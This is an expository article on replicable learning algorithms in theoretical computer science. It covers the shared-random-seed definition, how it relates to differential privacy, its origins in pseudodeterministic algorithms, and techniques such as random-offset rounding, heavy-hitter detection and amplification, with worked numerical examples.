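# Replicable learning algorithms: the definition with a shared random seed and its connection to differential privacy

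## What does it mean for a learning algorithm to be replicable?

A randomised learning algorithm is replicable if, with high probability, it returns exactly the same output when run twice on separate samples from the same source, using the same random bits. Theoretical computer scientists introduced this property in 2021, partly because later teams could not repeat many published findings in other sciences. Replicability is closely related to differential privacy, the standard mathematical guarantee that a computation reveals little about any one person in its data.

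Replicability requires two runs to match exactly, which is hard to achieve even for a simple estimate. Two teams want to know what share of a large population holds some opinion, and the true share is one half. Each team questions 40,000 people at random and reports the sample average. One team counts 19,948 yes answers and reports 0.4987; the other counts 20,048 and reports 0.5012. Both estimates are within 0.01 of the truth, which each team had a better than 99.9 per cent chance of achieving. But the reports differ, as they nearly always will, because the chance that two teams of this size get the same count is about 1 in 350. With 160,000 people per team, the averages tend to be closer together, but the number of plausible counts grows and the chance of an exact match falls to about 1 in 700. A replicable algorithm therefore has to do something other than report the average.

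### Samples, seeds and tasks

The theory models the population as a *data distribution* D, which assigns a probability to every possible record. An *independent sample* S consists of n records, each drawn from D without regard to the others. A *randomised algorithm* A takes the sample and a *seed* r, a string of random bits that it might use to shuffle the records or pick a cut-off. The notation A(S; r) separates the randomness of the sample from that of the seed. Together, S and r fully determine the output.

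To define accuracy, we must specify which answers are good enough. *Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) does this with a *statistical task*, which is a collection of distributions, each paired with a set of acceptable outputs. An algorithm solves the task with *failure probability* β if, for every distribution in the collection, its output is acceptable with probability at least 1−β over the sample and the seed. In the opinion survey, the acceptable outputs for a true share p are all the numbers between p−0.01 and p+0.01, so two runs can both be accurate and still return different numbers.

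Much of the theory concerns learning a classifier from labelled examples. Each record is an example x with a label, 0 or 1, and the algorithm must return a rule h that predicts the labels of new examples. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels an example drawn from D. In the *realizable* setting, some rule f in a known class H produced all the labels, and the algorithm must find a rule with error at most α. In the *agnostic* setting, the labels may contain noise or follow no rule in H, and the algorithm must find a rule whose error is within α of the smallest error that any rule in H achieves. In both settings, the algorithm may fail with probability at most β.

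Thresholds on a line are a simple example. Each rule labels numbers 1 if they are at or above some cut-off and 0 if they are below it. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.5 and the learner uses the smallest number labeled 1 in its sample as its cut-off. One sample might give 0.5003 and another 0.5001, so the learner would return two different rules, though both are very accurate.

The *VC dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. A single point can receive either label, but given two points, no threshold labels the left-hand one 1 and the right-hand one 0. The VC dimension affects how much data is needed for accuracy. The share of a sample that a rule labels 1 can differ from the true probability of that label. By a classical bound that Bun and colleagues use, the chance that the difference is γ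 or more for at least one rule in a class of VC dimension d is at most 4(2n)^d · e^(−γ²n/8), where n is the sample size. With γ = 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this gives about 51,000 examples for d = 1 and about 453,000 for d = 10, so the requirement grows roughly in proportion to the dimension.

Such a bound does little to ensure exact agreement. Applied to errors, it keeps the measured error of every rule close to its true error, but a fresh sample can still reverse the order of two rules that are almost tied.

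The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time are at distance 0.1. Older notions of stability in learning theory often require the output distributions of two runs to be close in this sense or a similar one, whereas replicability concerns whether the outputs themselves match. An algorithm that ignores its data and picks one of 1,000 items uniformly at random has the same output distribution on every sample, so the distance is zero. Two runs of this algorithm always agree if they share a seed, but with separate seeds they agree with probability 1/1,000.

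### The definition

An algorithm A is *ρ-replicable* if, for every data distribution D,

Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S₁ and S₂ are independent samples of n records from D and r is the seed. The probability covers the two samples and the seed, all of which are random. The two runs share the seed, the algorithm and the sample size. The distribution stays fixed throughout, though nobody who runs the algorithm needs to know it. With ρ = 0.05, two runs disagree at most one time in twenty. Researchers have kept this formula since the first papers, and it appears in the same form in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026).

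In the use Bun and colleagues have in mind, one research team publishes its analysis as an algorithm, along with the random choices made in running it. A second team then checks the conclusion by running the same algorithm with the same random choices on its own data.

The definition fixes the distribution before drawing the random seed, so it does not guarantee that a single seed works for every distribution. It also averages over seeds, whereas a two-parameter version separates the proportion of good seeds from how reliably a good seed gives the same answer on different samples. If each run draws its own seed, the probability of agreement is called global stability and is much harder to bring close to 1.

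The definition does not require accuracy either. An algorithm that always returns 0.5 is perfectly replicable, with ρ = 0, but useless for almost every survey. Theorems in this area therefore always pair replicability with accuracy on some statistical task. The algorithm must be accurate only on the distributions in the task, but it must be replicable on all distributions. For example, an algorithm that learns classifiers in the realizable setting must still be replicable when no rule in the class fits the labels, even though it need not be accurate there.

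### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what an output can reveal about any single record. Two datasets are *neighbouring* if they differ in one record. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set O of outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

Here the probability is only over the internal randomness of A, since the datasets are arbitrary and fixed. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, replacing one person's record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.105.

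The standard example of differential privacy is a noisy count. A survey firm wants to publish the number of yes answers, which changes by at most 1 when one answer changes. The firm adds random noise z from the Laplace distribution, which has density (ε/2) · e^(−ε|z|). If the true count is c, the firm publishes y when the noise equals y−c. If changing one answer had made the count c′, the noise would have to equal y−c′ to give the same y. These two noise values differ by at most 1, so their densities differ by a factor of at most e^ε for every y. The published count is therefore (ε, 0)-differentially private. At ε = 0.1 the noise has an average size of 10, which changes the share of yes answers among 40,000 people by 0.00025, about a tenth of the typical sampling error.

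This private algorithm is far from replicable. If the two survey teams use it with the same seed, they add the same noise z and publish 19,948 + z and 20,048 + z, which still differ by 100.

Replicability does not imply differential privacy either. Suppose an algorithm reads 40,000 yes-or-no answers in order and returns 1 if the first 20,000 are yes and the rest are no, and 0 otherwise. No distribution produces that exact sequence with probability above 2^(−40,000), so two runs practically always agree. But changing one record of that dataset changes the output from 1 to 0 with certainty, which violates differential privacy for every δ below 1. Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one record in any possible dataset, whereas replicability covers only typical samples from a distribution but allows all the records to change at once.

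Replicability also differs from differential privacy in that its random seed can be public. The firm has to keep its noise secret, because anyone who knows z can subtract it and recover the exact count. Given these differences, it is surprising that Bun and colleagues could convert each kind of algorithm into the other for a broad class of statistical tasks. The conversions require more data and, in one direction, sometimes more computing time.

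### Where the definition came from

The formula comes from work on randomised search. Many search problems have a large number of correct answers. For example, a randomised algorithm can find a non-zero point of a polynomial in several variables that is not identically zero by trying points at random. A second run will probably return a different point. In *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, Gat and Goldwasser (2011) built algorithms that return one particular correct answer with high probability, and named them Bellagio algorithms. According to *Pseudodeterministic Communication Complexity* (2025), Huynh and Nordström arrived at the same idea independently while studying proof length. Researchers now call such algorithms *pseudodeterministic*. On every valid input x, two runs with separate seeds must satisfy Pr[A(x, r₁) = A(x, r₂)]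 ≥ 2/3, and repetition can raise this probability close to 1.

A closer forerunner is *Reproducibility and Pseudo-Determinism in Log-Space* (Grossman and Liu, 2018), which studies algorithms with very little memory. Such an algorithm may print an answer too long to store, so it cannot save the answer and print it again. Grossman and Liu showed that a broad class of search problems can be solved by algorithms whose output depends, with high probability, only on the first few random bits they draw. The number of these bits is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. The algorithm saves them, runs again with fresh randomness for everything else, and gets the same answer.

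Impagliazzo, Lei and Sorrell adapted pseudodeterminism to learning in a 2021 workshop paper, *Reproducibility in Learning*. Pseudodeterminism fixes the input and varies the seed, whereas their version fixes the seed and varies the sample, with the unknown distribution taking the place of the fixed input. Toniann Pitassi joined them for the full version, presented at the theory conference STOC. In that version, *Reproducibility in Learning*, Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022) also showed that splitting the random bits into a shared part and a fresh part, as Grossman and Liu do, has no advantage in this setting, so an algorithm can share them all.

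Their motive came from outside computer science. Both versions open with the replication crisis, citing the biotechnology company Amgen, which could replicate only 6 of 53 landmark studies in haematology and oncology, and a 2016 survey in which 70 per cent of researchers said they had tried and failed to replicate someone else's finding. More recently, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated studies from 164 papers and found a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original for 49.3 per cent of the papers. Across thirteen tests of whether a replication had succeeded, the success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that at typical sample sizes such tests cannot reliably determine whether one study replicated another.

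Requiring identical output would remove that kind of dispute, but it would address only part of the crisis. Impagliazzo and colleagues blame much of the trouble on researchers who try many analyses and report the most significant one, and the formula protects against this only if the algorithm includes that selection step. The formula also assumes that both teams sample from the same distribution, while Tyner and colleagues stress that real replications always differ from the original in participants, settings and measurements.

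Privacy research independently led to a similar definition. Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi (2021), in *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling*, studied learning from users who each hold many examples, such as phone owners, and wanted to protect everything a user contributes at once. If nearly all users could compute the same classifier from their own data, a private vote would select it, since one user can change only one vote. Earlier methods produced a common classifier too rarely for this to work with a reasonable number of users. Ghazi and colleagues solved the problem by giving all users the same random bits. They named the resulting property *pseudo-global stability*, and it is equivalent to ρ-replicability up to polynomial factors in the parameters. They thank Sorrell for pointing them to the parallel paper.

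### "Reproducible" and "replicable"

The founding papers use the word "reproducible" for what researchers now call "replicable". Scientific fields had long used the two words inconsistently, some in exactly opposite senses. The U.S. National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for consistent results from studies that each collect their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) had used the words the other way round until it swapped them in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records. Impagliazzo and colleagues later added a footnote regretting that they had not known of the guidance, and Bun and colleagues adopted "replicable" because the definition compares runs on different samples.

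The new name fits the National Academies' distinction between old and new data better than it fits the ACM's wording. Under the ACM's definition, a team replicates a computational result by obtaining it with tools the team developed independently, but here the second team reuses the first team's algorithm and even its random bits. The National Academies' definition of a successful replication requires only that the results of two studies be consistent given the uncertainty in what is being measured, not that they be identical, and 0.4987 and 0.5012 already agree by that standard.

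## How does the definition separate a success threshold from a probability over seeds?

The parameter ρ combines two causes of disagreement, unlucky samples and unlucky seeds. Suppose two algorithms both have ρ = 0.01. One may disagree with itself about 1 per cent of the time whatever the seed. The other may always agree with itself on 98 per cent of seeds and return either of two answers with equal probability on the remaining 2 per cent. The difference matters once a team has published its seed, because everyone who reruns the analysis must then use that seed.

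Impagliazzo and colleagues also give a version with two parameters, which keeps the causes apart. Fix a data distribution D. A seed r is *η-good* for D if there is a single output z_r, the *canonical output*, with

Pr[A(S; r) = z_r] ≥ 1 − η,

where the probability is over the sample alone. The algorithm is *(η, ν)-replicable* if, for every D, a random seed is η-good with probability at least 1−ν. The success threshold 1−η is a standard that each seed either meets or misses, and 1−ν is the share of seeds that must meet it.

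### A survey with a random cut-off

A pollster wants to know whether a majority holds some opinion. "Yes" is acceptable if the true share p is above 0.6, "no" is acceptable if p is below 0.4, and either answer is acceptable in between. The algorithm uses its seed to pick a cut-off c uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6, and returns "yes" if the share of 40,000 people polled who hold the opinion is at least c.

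Let p = 0.5, so that the average has a standard deviation of 0.0025. On practically every sample, a seed that gives c = 0.52 leads to "no" and a seed that gives c = 0.48 leads to "yes". If p were 0.55, both seeds would lead to "yes". The canonical output therefore depends on both the seed and the population.

Whether a seed is good also depends on the population. For example, the cut-off c = 0.5 is good when p = 0.55 but bad when p = 0.5, because the average is then as likely to land above it as below. Every cut-off is bad for the population whose true share equals it, so no seed is good for all populations. This is why the definition fixes D before the seed is drawn.

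A seed is 0.1-good if its cut-off is at least 0.0032 from p. The bad cut-offs fill a strip 0.0064 wide, which is 3.2 per cent of the available range, so the algorithm is (0.1, 0.032)-replicable. Raising the success threshold from 90 to 99 per cent widens the strip to 5.8 per cent of the range, so the algorithm is also (0.01, 0.058)-replicable. Two runs disagree when the shared cut-off falls between their averages. These differ by 0.0028 on average, and the range is 0.2 wide, so ρ is about 1.4 per cent.

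### Converting between one parameter and two

An (η, ν)-replicable algorithm is ρ-replicable with ρ ≤ 2η + ν. The seed is bad with probability at most ν. If it is good, each of the two runs misses the canonical output with probability at most η. The runs can disagree only if at least one of them misses, which happens with probability at most 2η. For the cut-off survey, the pair (0.01, 0.058) gives a bound of 7.8 per cent, well above the true disagreement probability of 1.4 per cent.

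In the other direction, a ρ-replicable algorithm is (ρ/ν, ν)-replicable for any ν between ρ and 1. Let b be the fraction of seeds that are not η-good. With such a seed, every output has probability below 1−η, so two runs return different outputs with probability above η. Over all seeds, two runs therefore differ with probability at least bη. This probability is at most ρ, so b ≤ ρ/η, and setting η = ρ/ν gives b ≤ ν.

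These conversions lose a good deal. From ρ = 0.01, Bun and colleagues take ν = 0.1 and get (0.1, 0.1), but converting that pair back gives only ρ ≤ 0.3. The round trip gives 2ρ/ν + ν, and even the best choice of ν only lowers this to 2√(2ρ), or about 0.28. The loss is real, because the runs of a (0.1, 0.1)-replicable algorithm can disagree 27 per cent of the time. This happens if they always disagree on a tenth of seeds and, on the rest, each run returns the canonical output nine times in ten and something new each other time. Theorists mostly tolerate such losses because an algorithm with a weak guarantee can reach a strong one by using more data.

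Bun and colleagues state the first conversion with the parameters swapped, saying that a (ρ, ν)-replicable algorithm is "ρ + 2ν-replicable", where their ρ is η here. Their claim assumes that η is no larger than ν, and in that range the printed bound is true but weaker than it need be. Outside that range it can fail. Suppose η = 0.1, ν = 0 and there are two possible outputs. Each run returns the canonical output with probability 0.9, and the runs disagree when exactly one of them misses it, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The printed formula gives a bound of 0.1, which is too low, whereas 2η + ν gives 0.2.

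### Pseudo-global stability

The pseudo-global stability of Ghazi and colleagues has the same two levels, with accuracy built in. A learner is (α, β)-accurate and (η′, ν′)-pseudo-globally stable if every seed r has a rule h_r, which may depend on D, that meets two conditions:

- For at least a share 1−β of seeds, h_r has error at most α.
- For at least a share ν′ of seeds, the learner returns h_r with probability at least η′ over samples.

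Here η′ and ν′ are the success threshold and the share of good seeds themselves, so a (0.1, 0.1) guarantee becomes (0.9, 0.9).

The accuracy condition applies to the canonical rule, not to the rule a particular run returns. Ghazi and colleagues need this because their private vote selects the rule that most users computed, which is h_r. Ordinary accuracy nearly implies the condition. If a good seed has an unacceptable canonical output, the algorithm fails on that seed with probability at least 1−η. If the overall failure probability is β, the share of such seeds is therefore at most β/(1−η). For β = 0.05 and η = 0.1, this bound is 5.6 per cent. Conversely, if the canonical rule is accurate for a share 1−β of seeds, a run returns an inaccurate rule with probability at most β + ν + η.

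In *Replicability and Stability in Learning*, Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023) use ρ for the probability that two runs agree. An algorithm that is 0.99-replicable under their convention is 0.01-replicable under that of Impagliazzo and colleagues. If an algorithm is 0.01-replicable under Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff's convention, two runs may disagree 99 per cent of the time. They use this convention because they mainly study runs with separate seeds, where the probability of agreement often cannot be close to 1.

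### Every distribution or just one

Impagliazzo and colleagues define replicability with respect to a given distribution D, while Bun and colleagues include "for every distribution" in the definition. The property is trivial for a single known D, since an algorithm can ignore its sample and always return the right answer for D. The difficulty is making one algorithm work for every distribution.

In a middle case, the learner knows how the examples are distributed but not which rule labels them. The algorithm can use that distribution, but it has to work for every rule in the class. Zhang (2026), in *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning*, found that with this knowledge, the data requirement for finite classes grows with 1/ρ instead of 1/ρ².

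Some papers also relax the requirement that an algorithm be replicable outside its task. Zhang and Ghazi and colleagues require two runs to agree only when some rule in the class produced the labels, so their learners may give different outputs across runs when the labels are noisy.

The definition requires agreement on every distribution, which helps when two teams sample from slightly different populations. If D₁ and D₂ are at total variation distance t, they share a common distribution D, and each draws a record from D with probability 1−t. All 2n records in the two samples come from D with probability (1−t)^(2n), and in that case the runs agree with probability at least 1−ρ. The overall probability of agreement is therefore at least (1−t)^(2n) · (1−ρ). Bun and colleagues give this argument, though their printed bound has ρ where 1−ρ belongs. The argument requires the algorithm to be replicable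 on D, which may lie outside the task it was built for.

With 40,000 people per team, the factor (1−t)^(2n) is 0.92 at t = 10⁻⁶ and 0.0003 at t = 10⁻⁴. The second value is far too pessimistic for many algorithms. If the true shares in two populations differ by 10⁻⁴, runs of the cut-off survey disagree only about 1.4 per cent of the time.

### Identical or merely close

For classifiers, Zhang specifies that exact equality means the two rules match at every point, including points that D never produces. Two different thresholds therefore count as different outputs even if no example falls between them.

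Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2025), in *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, study two looser requirements. An algorithm is *pointwise* replicable if, for each fixed example x, the two rules give x different labels with probability below ρ. Such an algorithm can still rarely return the same rule twice. For example, if two rules differ at each of 100 points independently with probability 0.01, they differ on at least one point with probability 0.63. An algorithm is *approximately* replicable if, with probability above 1 − ρ, the two rules differ on at most a fraction γ of examples drawn from D.

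Accurate numerical estimates are automatically close, since two estimates within α of the truth are within 2α of each other. The survey results 0.4987 and 0.5012, for example, would count as close. Accuracy doesn't guarantee closeness for classifiers, because equally accurate rules can be far apart. If every label is a fair coin flip, the rule that labels everything 1 and the rule that labels everything 0 have the same error but disagree on every input.

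Exact equality has the advantage that anything computed from identical outputs is also identical. Outputs that are merely close can lead to different conclusions, as when estimates of 0.4987 and 0.5012 give opposite answers to whether a majority said yes. But requiring exact equality makes some basic problems unsolvable. No algorithm can replicably learn thresholds on the whole real line, whereas Hopkins and colleagues give an approximately replicable learner for them.

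Their third variant, *semi-replicability*, still requires the two runs to produce exactly the same output, but lets them share a set of unlabelled examples as well as the seed. This sharing is enough to learn every class of finite VC dimension. They prove that all three variants still need shared randomness.

### Public and private random bits

Impagliazzo and colleagues have a short proof that an algorithm never agrees with itself more often by keeping some of its random bits private, as Grossman and Liu do. Fix the distribution and the public bits, which both runs share. Let q_R(z) be the probability, over samples, that the algorithm returns z when its private bits equal R. Two runs that share R both return z with probability q_R(z)², so on average over R they agree with probability

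Σ_z E[q_R(z)²].

Two runs that draw their private bits separately agree with probability

Σ_z (E[q_R(z)])².

The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so each term in the upper sum is at least as large as the corresponding term in the lower sum. This holds for every choice of public bits, so it also holds on average over them.

Sharing randomness can make two runs much more likely to agree. Suppose an algorithm uses one fair random bit to choose between two procedures. One returns "yes" on 90 per cent of samples, and the other returns "no" on 90 per cent. Two runs on independent samples agree with probability 0.82 if they share the bit and 0.5 if each flips its own.

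Sharing everything means recording and publishing a longer string, though the string need not be very long. According to *The Role of Randomness in Stability* (Hopkins and Moran, 2025), if ℓ shared bits are enough for two runs to agree more than half the time, then ℓ + log₂(1/ρ) bits, rounded up, are enough for ρ-replicability, though possibly with much more data. For ρ = 0.01, that means seven extra bits. Zhang shows that even for a learning problem with two possible examples, the seed must have at least (1−4β)/(2ρ) possible values, however large the sample. With β = ρ = 0.01, this is 48 values, or six bits.

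### Keeping the random string in step

The two runs must share a random string and also use each bit of it for the same purpose. Suppose some people in the cut-off survey answer "undecided", and the program flips a coin to count each of them as a yes or a no before it draws its cut-off. If one team has 800 undecided people and the other has 870, their cut-offs come from different parts of the string and are independent. If the true share is one half after the undecided answers are split, the chance of disagreement rises from 1.4 per cent to about 50 per cent.

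No test of accuracy would reveal this fault, because on any given dataset the faulty program returns "yes" exactly as often as one that draws its cut-off first. As Chase and colleagues point out, replicability depends on how an algorithm uses its randomness, whereas agreement under separate seeds depends only on its output distribution for each input. Drawing the cut-off before flipping any coins solves the problem in the survey.

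Larger programs need a more general solution. Impagliazzo and colleagues encountered this problem in boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one. In each round, their algorithm randomly keeps or rejects examples, with probabilities that depend on the earlier classifiers, and trains the next classifier on the examples it keeps. The number of random bits this selection uses depends on the sample, so if training took the next unused bits, it would start at a different place in the random string in each run.

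If the programmer can bound the number of bits each subroutine needs, they can cut the string into chunks in advance. Otherwise they can assign alternating positions. With three subroutines, one uses the bits at positions 1, 4, 7 and so on, another uses 2, 5, 8, and the last uses 3, 6, 9. No two subroutines use the same bit, however many bits each one needs.

Taking turns requires knowing the number of subroutine calls in advance. When that number is unknown, Bun and colleagues assign the bits along the diagonals of a grid with one row per call. The first call gets positions 1, 2, 4, 7, the second gets 3, 5, 8, the third gets 6, 9, and so on. This scheme uses more of the string. For ten calls of at most 100 bits each, it needs at most 6,105 bits, while taking turns needs at most 1,000.

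The calls still need a fixed order, and the program has to reserve bits even for calls that a particular run skips. Zhang does this in a learner that splits the examples into blocks and tries random labellings for each block until one is acceptable. Each block has its own reserved part of the string and a limit on attempts, after which the learner uses a default labelling.

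## How does a shared seed make two runs return the same output?

In the cut-off survey, the seed fixes the cut-off before either team sees any data, so two slightly different averages usually lead to the same answer. Impagliazzo and colleagues apply the same idea to numerical answers. They start with the *statistical query*, which asks for the average of a function φ over the data source, where φ assigns each record a number between 0 and 1. The answer may be off by at most a tolerance τ. In an opinion survey, φ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, so the average is the share of yes answers.

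### Rounding to a random grid

Rounding can remove small differences. If both teams round to the nearest tenth, 0.4987 and 0.5012 both become 0.5. But a fixed rounding rule has fixed boundaries, and the true share may lie on one. If the true share is 0.55, about half of all samples round to 0.5 and the rest to 0.6, so two runs disagree about half the time. Larger samples don't help, because their averages still fall on both sides of 0.55.

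The replicable algorithm therefore takes the position of the boundaries from the seed:

1. Compute the sample average.
2. Use the seed to draw an offset uniformly between 0 and w, and cut the range from 0 to 1 at the offset, the offset plus w, the offset plus 2w, and so on.
3. Return the midpoint of the interval that contains the average.

Suppose the cuts are w = 0.0926 apart and the seed gives an offset of 0.031. Two neighboring cuts are then at about 0.494 and 0.587. The averages 0.4987 and 0.5012 both lie between them, so both teams report the midpoint, 0.5403. If the seed gives an offset of 0.037 instead, a cut at about 0.500 separates the two averages, and the teams report different midpoints, 0.4537 and 0.5463.

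Two runs disagree only if a cut falls between their averages. The cuts are w apart and the offset is uniform, so a gap of length g contains a cut with probability g/w. For the two averages above, this is 0.0025/0.0926, or 2.7 per cent. For a given gap, the probability is the same wherever the averages lie, so it does not depend on the population mean.

Rounding makes the answer less accurate, and the reported 0.5403 is much further from the truth than either average. The 2021 workshop version by Impagliazzo and colleagues gives the simplest form of this tradeoff. Its algorithm rounds any estimate with error at most t on a grid of width 20t. The rounded answer has error at most 11t, and two runs disagree with probability at most 1/10 + 2β, where β is the probability that one estimate has error greater than t.

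### What the rounding costs

To keep the final error within τ, the sample average has to be more accurate than τ, because rounding adds an error of up to w/2. If the average is within t of the truth, the condition is

t + w/2 = τ.

The second condition concerns agreement. At least one of the two averages misses the truth by more than t with probability at most 2β. Otherwise the averages are at most 2t apart, and a cut falls between them with probability at most 2t/w. Two runs are therefore ρ-replicable if

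2β + 2t/w = ρ.

Solving the two equations gives

w = 2τ/(1 + ρ − 2β) and t = τ(ρ − 2β)/(1 + ρ − 2β).

The average of n = ln(2/β)/(2t²) samples is within t of the true mean with probability at least 1−β, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages.

With τ = 0.05, ρ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the interval width is about 0.093 and the average has to be accurate to about 0.0037, which requires n ≈ 193,000 samples. An ordinary estimate with the same tolerance and failure probability needs ln(2/β)/(2τ²) ≈ 1,060 samples.

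The replicable estimate needs about 182 times as much data as an ordinary estimate. Subtracting the two failure probabilities from the allowed probability of disagreement leaves 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08, so the intervals have to be 2/0.08 = 25 times as wide as t. Half an interval is 12.5t, and the error of the average adds another t, so τ = 13.5t. The average therefore has to be 13.5 times as accurate as an ordinary estimate. Since the error shrinks with the square root of n, this takes 13.5² ≈ 182 times the data. In general the factor is (1 + 1/(ρ−2β))², which is close to 1/ρ² when ρ is small and β is much smaller than ρ. Halving ρ to 0.05 while keeping β at 0.01 raises n to about 1.25 million.

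These formulas are conservative because they assume the two averages lie at opposite ends of the permitted range. With 193,000 yes-or-no answers, two averages typically differ by 0.0013, so the true chance of disagreement is at most about 1.4 per cent. If we use the typical gap instead of the largest one, and approximate the averages by a normal distribution, about 6,800 samples and intervals of width 0.069 are enough for ρ = 0.1. The number of samples needed still grows as 1/ρ², because the gap between two averages shrinks only as 1/√n and the intervals cannot be wider than 2τ.

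Drawing an offset from a continuous range would need an infinitely long seed, but a ten-bit seed can pick one of 1,024 equally spaced offsets, which raises the chance of disagreement by less than 0.001. In a related result, Zhang proves that a learner can learn an arbitrary labelling of d points with the best possible order of sample size, using a seed whose length is of order log d + log log n + log(1/ρ).

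Many learning algorithms use their data only through statistical queries, and rounding makes all of them replicable. Such an algorithm may choose each query based on earlier answers. Two runs that have received identical answers so far make the same next query, so their answers stay identical until a cut falls between their two averages for a query. Running each rounding with ρ/T in place of ρ is enough for T queries, as *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) notes. Each answer then needs about T² times as much data, though using grids in many dimensions can reduce this amount.

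### A random cut-off for frequent items

The seed can also supply a cut-off, which helps when the answer is a list. A *heavy hitter* is an item that a distribution produces with probability above a stated cut-off. For example, a shop might want a list of the products that make up at least 10 per cent of its sales. If one product makes up exactly 10 per cent, a fixed cut-off puts it on the list for about half of all samples.

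The formal task therefore allows some slack. Given a cut-off v and a slack s, the list must include every item with probability at least v+s and no item with probability below v−s. Items in between may appear or not. Impagliazzo and colleagues solve this task in three steps:

1. Draw Q₁ = ln(6/(ρ(v−s)))/(v−s) records. Every item that appears among them is a candidate.
2. Draw a much larger fresh sample, and estimate the probability of each candidate by its share of that sample.
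3. Use the seed to draw a cut-off v′ uniformly between v−s and v+s, and return the candidates whose estimated probability is at least v′.

Suppose v = 0.1 and s = 0.05, and three products make up 30, 12 and 7 per cent of sales, while thousands of others make up less than 1 per cent each. If v′ = 0.09, the list contains the first two products. If v′ = 0.13, it contains only the first. Both lists are acceptable, and two runs with the same seed use the same v′.

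The runs can still disagree if v′ lies very close to a product's true probability. If every estimate is accurate to within 0.001, they can disagree only when v′ is within 0.001 of 0.12 or 0.07. These two intervals have a total width of 0.004, and v′ can fall anywhere in a range of width 0.1, so the chance of disagreement is at most 4 per cent. The 30 per cent product cannot cause a disagreement, because its probability lies outside that range.

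A random cut-off rarely lies near a true probability because few items can have a large probability. At most 1/(v−s) items have probability v−s or more, which is at most 20 in this example. The two runs may disagree about one of these items if the cut-off falls in a narrow strip around its probability, and better estimates make the strips narrower. The two runs will pick up different candidates from the thousands of rare products in step 1, but step 3 removes them all.

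The proof bounds each step's failure probability by ρ/6. Step 1 fails if it misses an item whose true probability is at least v−s. It misses any one such item with probability at most (1−v+s)^Q₁, and the choice of Q₁ keeps the total over all such items below ρ/6. With ρ = 0.1, the shop needs only 142 records for this step. Step 2 fails if some estimate is off by more than ρs/(3Q₁), and step 3 fails if v′ is too close to a true probability. If no step fails, the output is the set of items whose true probability is at least v′. This set depends only on the distribution and the seed, so it is the canonical output. Each run returns it with probability at least 1−ρ/2, so two runs agree with probability at least 1−ρ.

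Step 2 uses nearly all the data, and the total sample size is of order 1/(ρ²s²(v−s)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. The workshop version drew more candidates than necessary, and its bound grew as 1/ρ⁴. A later bound, listed in *Replicable Composition* (Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues, 2026), is of order log(1/β)/(vs²ρ²), which is better for small v.

None of these bounds depends on the number of possible items, but algorithms that use only statistical queries can need more queries as that number grows. Suppose the distribution always produces the same one of N possible items, and the algorithm has to identify it. For any query with tolerance τ, some permissible answer is consistent with at least a share τ of the remaining possibilities. In the worst case, the algorithm therefore needs at least log N/log(1/τ) queries. With a trillion possible items and τ = 0.05, it needs at least ten queries,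 while a single record from the distribution would reveal the item.

Offsets and cut-offs work when the algorithm can compare numbers. For outputs with no natural order, such as classifiers, later algorithms often use correlated sampling. This method lets two runs with the same random bits draw from two similar distributions and usually get the same item.

### Making a weak guarantee strong

The heavy-hitters algorithm can also improve other replicable algorithms. If we fix the seed of an (η, ν)-replicable algorithm A, its output depends only on its n random samples, and a good seed produces its canonical output with probability at least 1−η. Finding that output is therefore a heavy-hitters problem in which each record is the output of one run of A on fresh samples.

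Impagliazzo and colleagues use this to build a more replicable algorithm, which draws k seeds for A from its own seed, where k is about 3 log₂(1/β), or 20 for β = 0.01. It runs A many times with the first seed and searches the outputs for a heavy hitter, using a random cut-off between 1/2 and 1−η. It returns the heavy hitter if it finds one and otherwise tries the next seed, giving up if all k seeds fail.

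A good seed has an output whose probability is above every possible cut-off, and only one output can have probability above 1/2, so the search finds the canonical output. If no output reaches probability 1/2, the search returns nothing. If the most likely output has a probability between 1/2 and 1−η, the result depends on the cut-off, but the shared randomness gives both runs the same cut-off, so they usually get the same result. Each search is (ρ/k)-replicable, so the two runs agree on all k seeds with probability at least 1−ρ.

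The new algorithm needs a sample of order

n · log³(1/β)/(ρ²(1/2 − η)²),

again leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. The factor 1/ρ² comes from the heavy-hitters search. Each search has to meet the stricter target ρ/k, which multiplies its cost by k², and there are k searches, which together give the cube of the logarithm. The factor (1/2−η)² measures the room for the random cut-off. As η approaches 1/2, the range from 1/2 to 1−η shrinks to nothing.

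The construction can start from a weak guarantee. It requires η and ν to be below 1/2. The earlier conversion gives η = ρ₀/ν, so a ρ₀-replicable algorithm can meet this requirement whenever ρ₀ is below 1/4. For example, the construction can turn an algorithm whose runs return different outputs a fifth of the time into one whose runs differ one time in a thousand.

However, the construction is impractical. Under the explicit formulas in the proof, turning a (0.1, 0.1)-replicable algorithm into one with ρ = 0.01 and β = 0.01 takes about 3 × 10¹³ runs of the original algorithm for each seed. A sharper analysis would reduce this number considerably, but the theorem is mainly useful for showing how the data requirement grows.

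Amplification also raises the failure probability somewhat. With η = 1/2, the earlier bound β/(1−η) equals 2β, so at most a fraction 2β of seeds have a wrong majority output. In the example, the first heavy hitter found is wrong with probability at most about 2.3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for A. In general, the failure probability is of order β + ρ.

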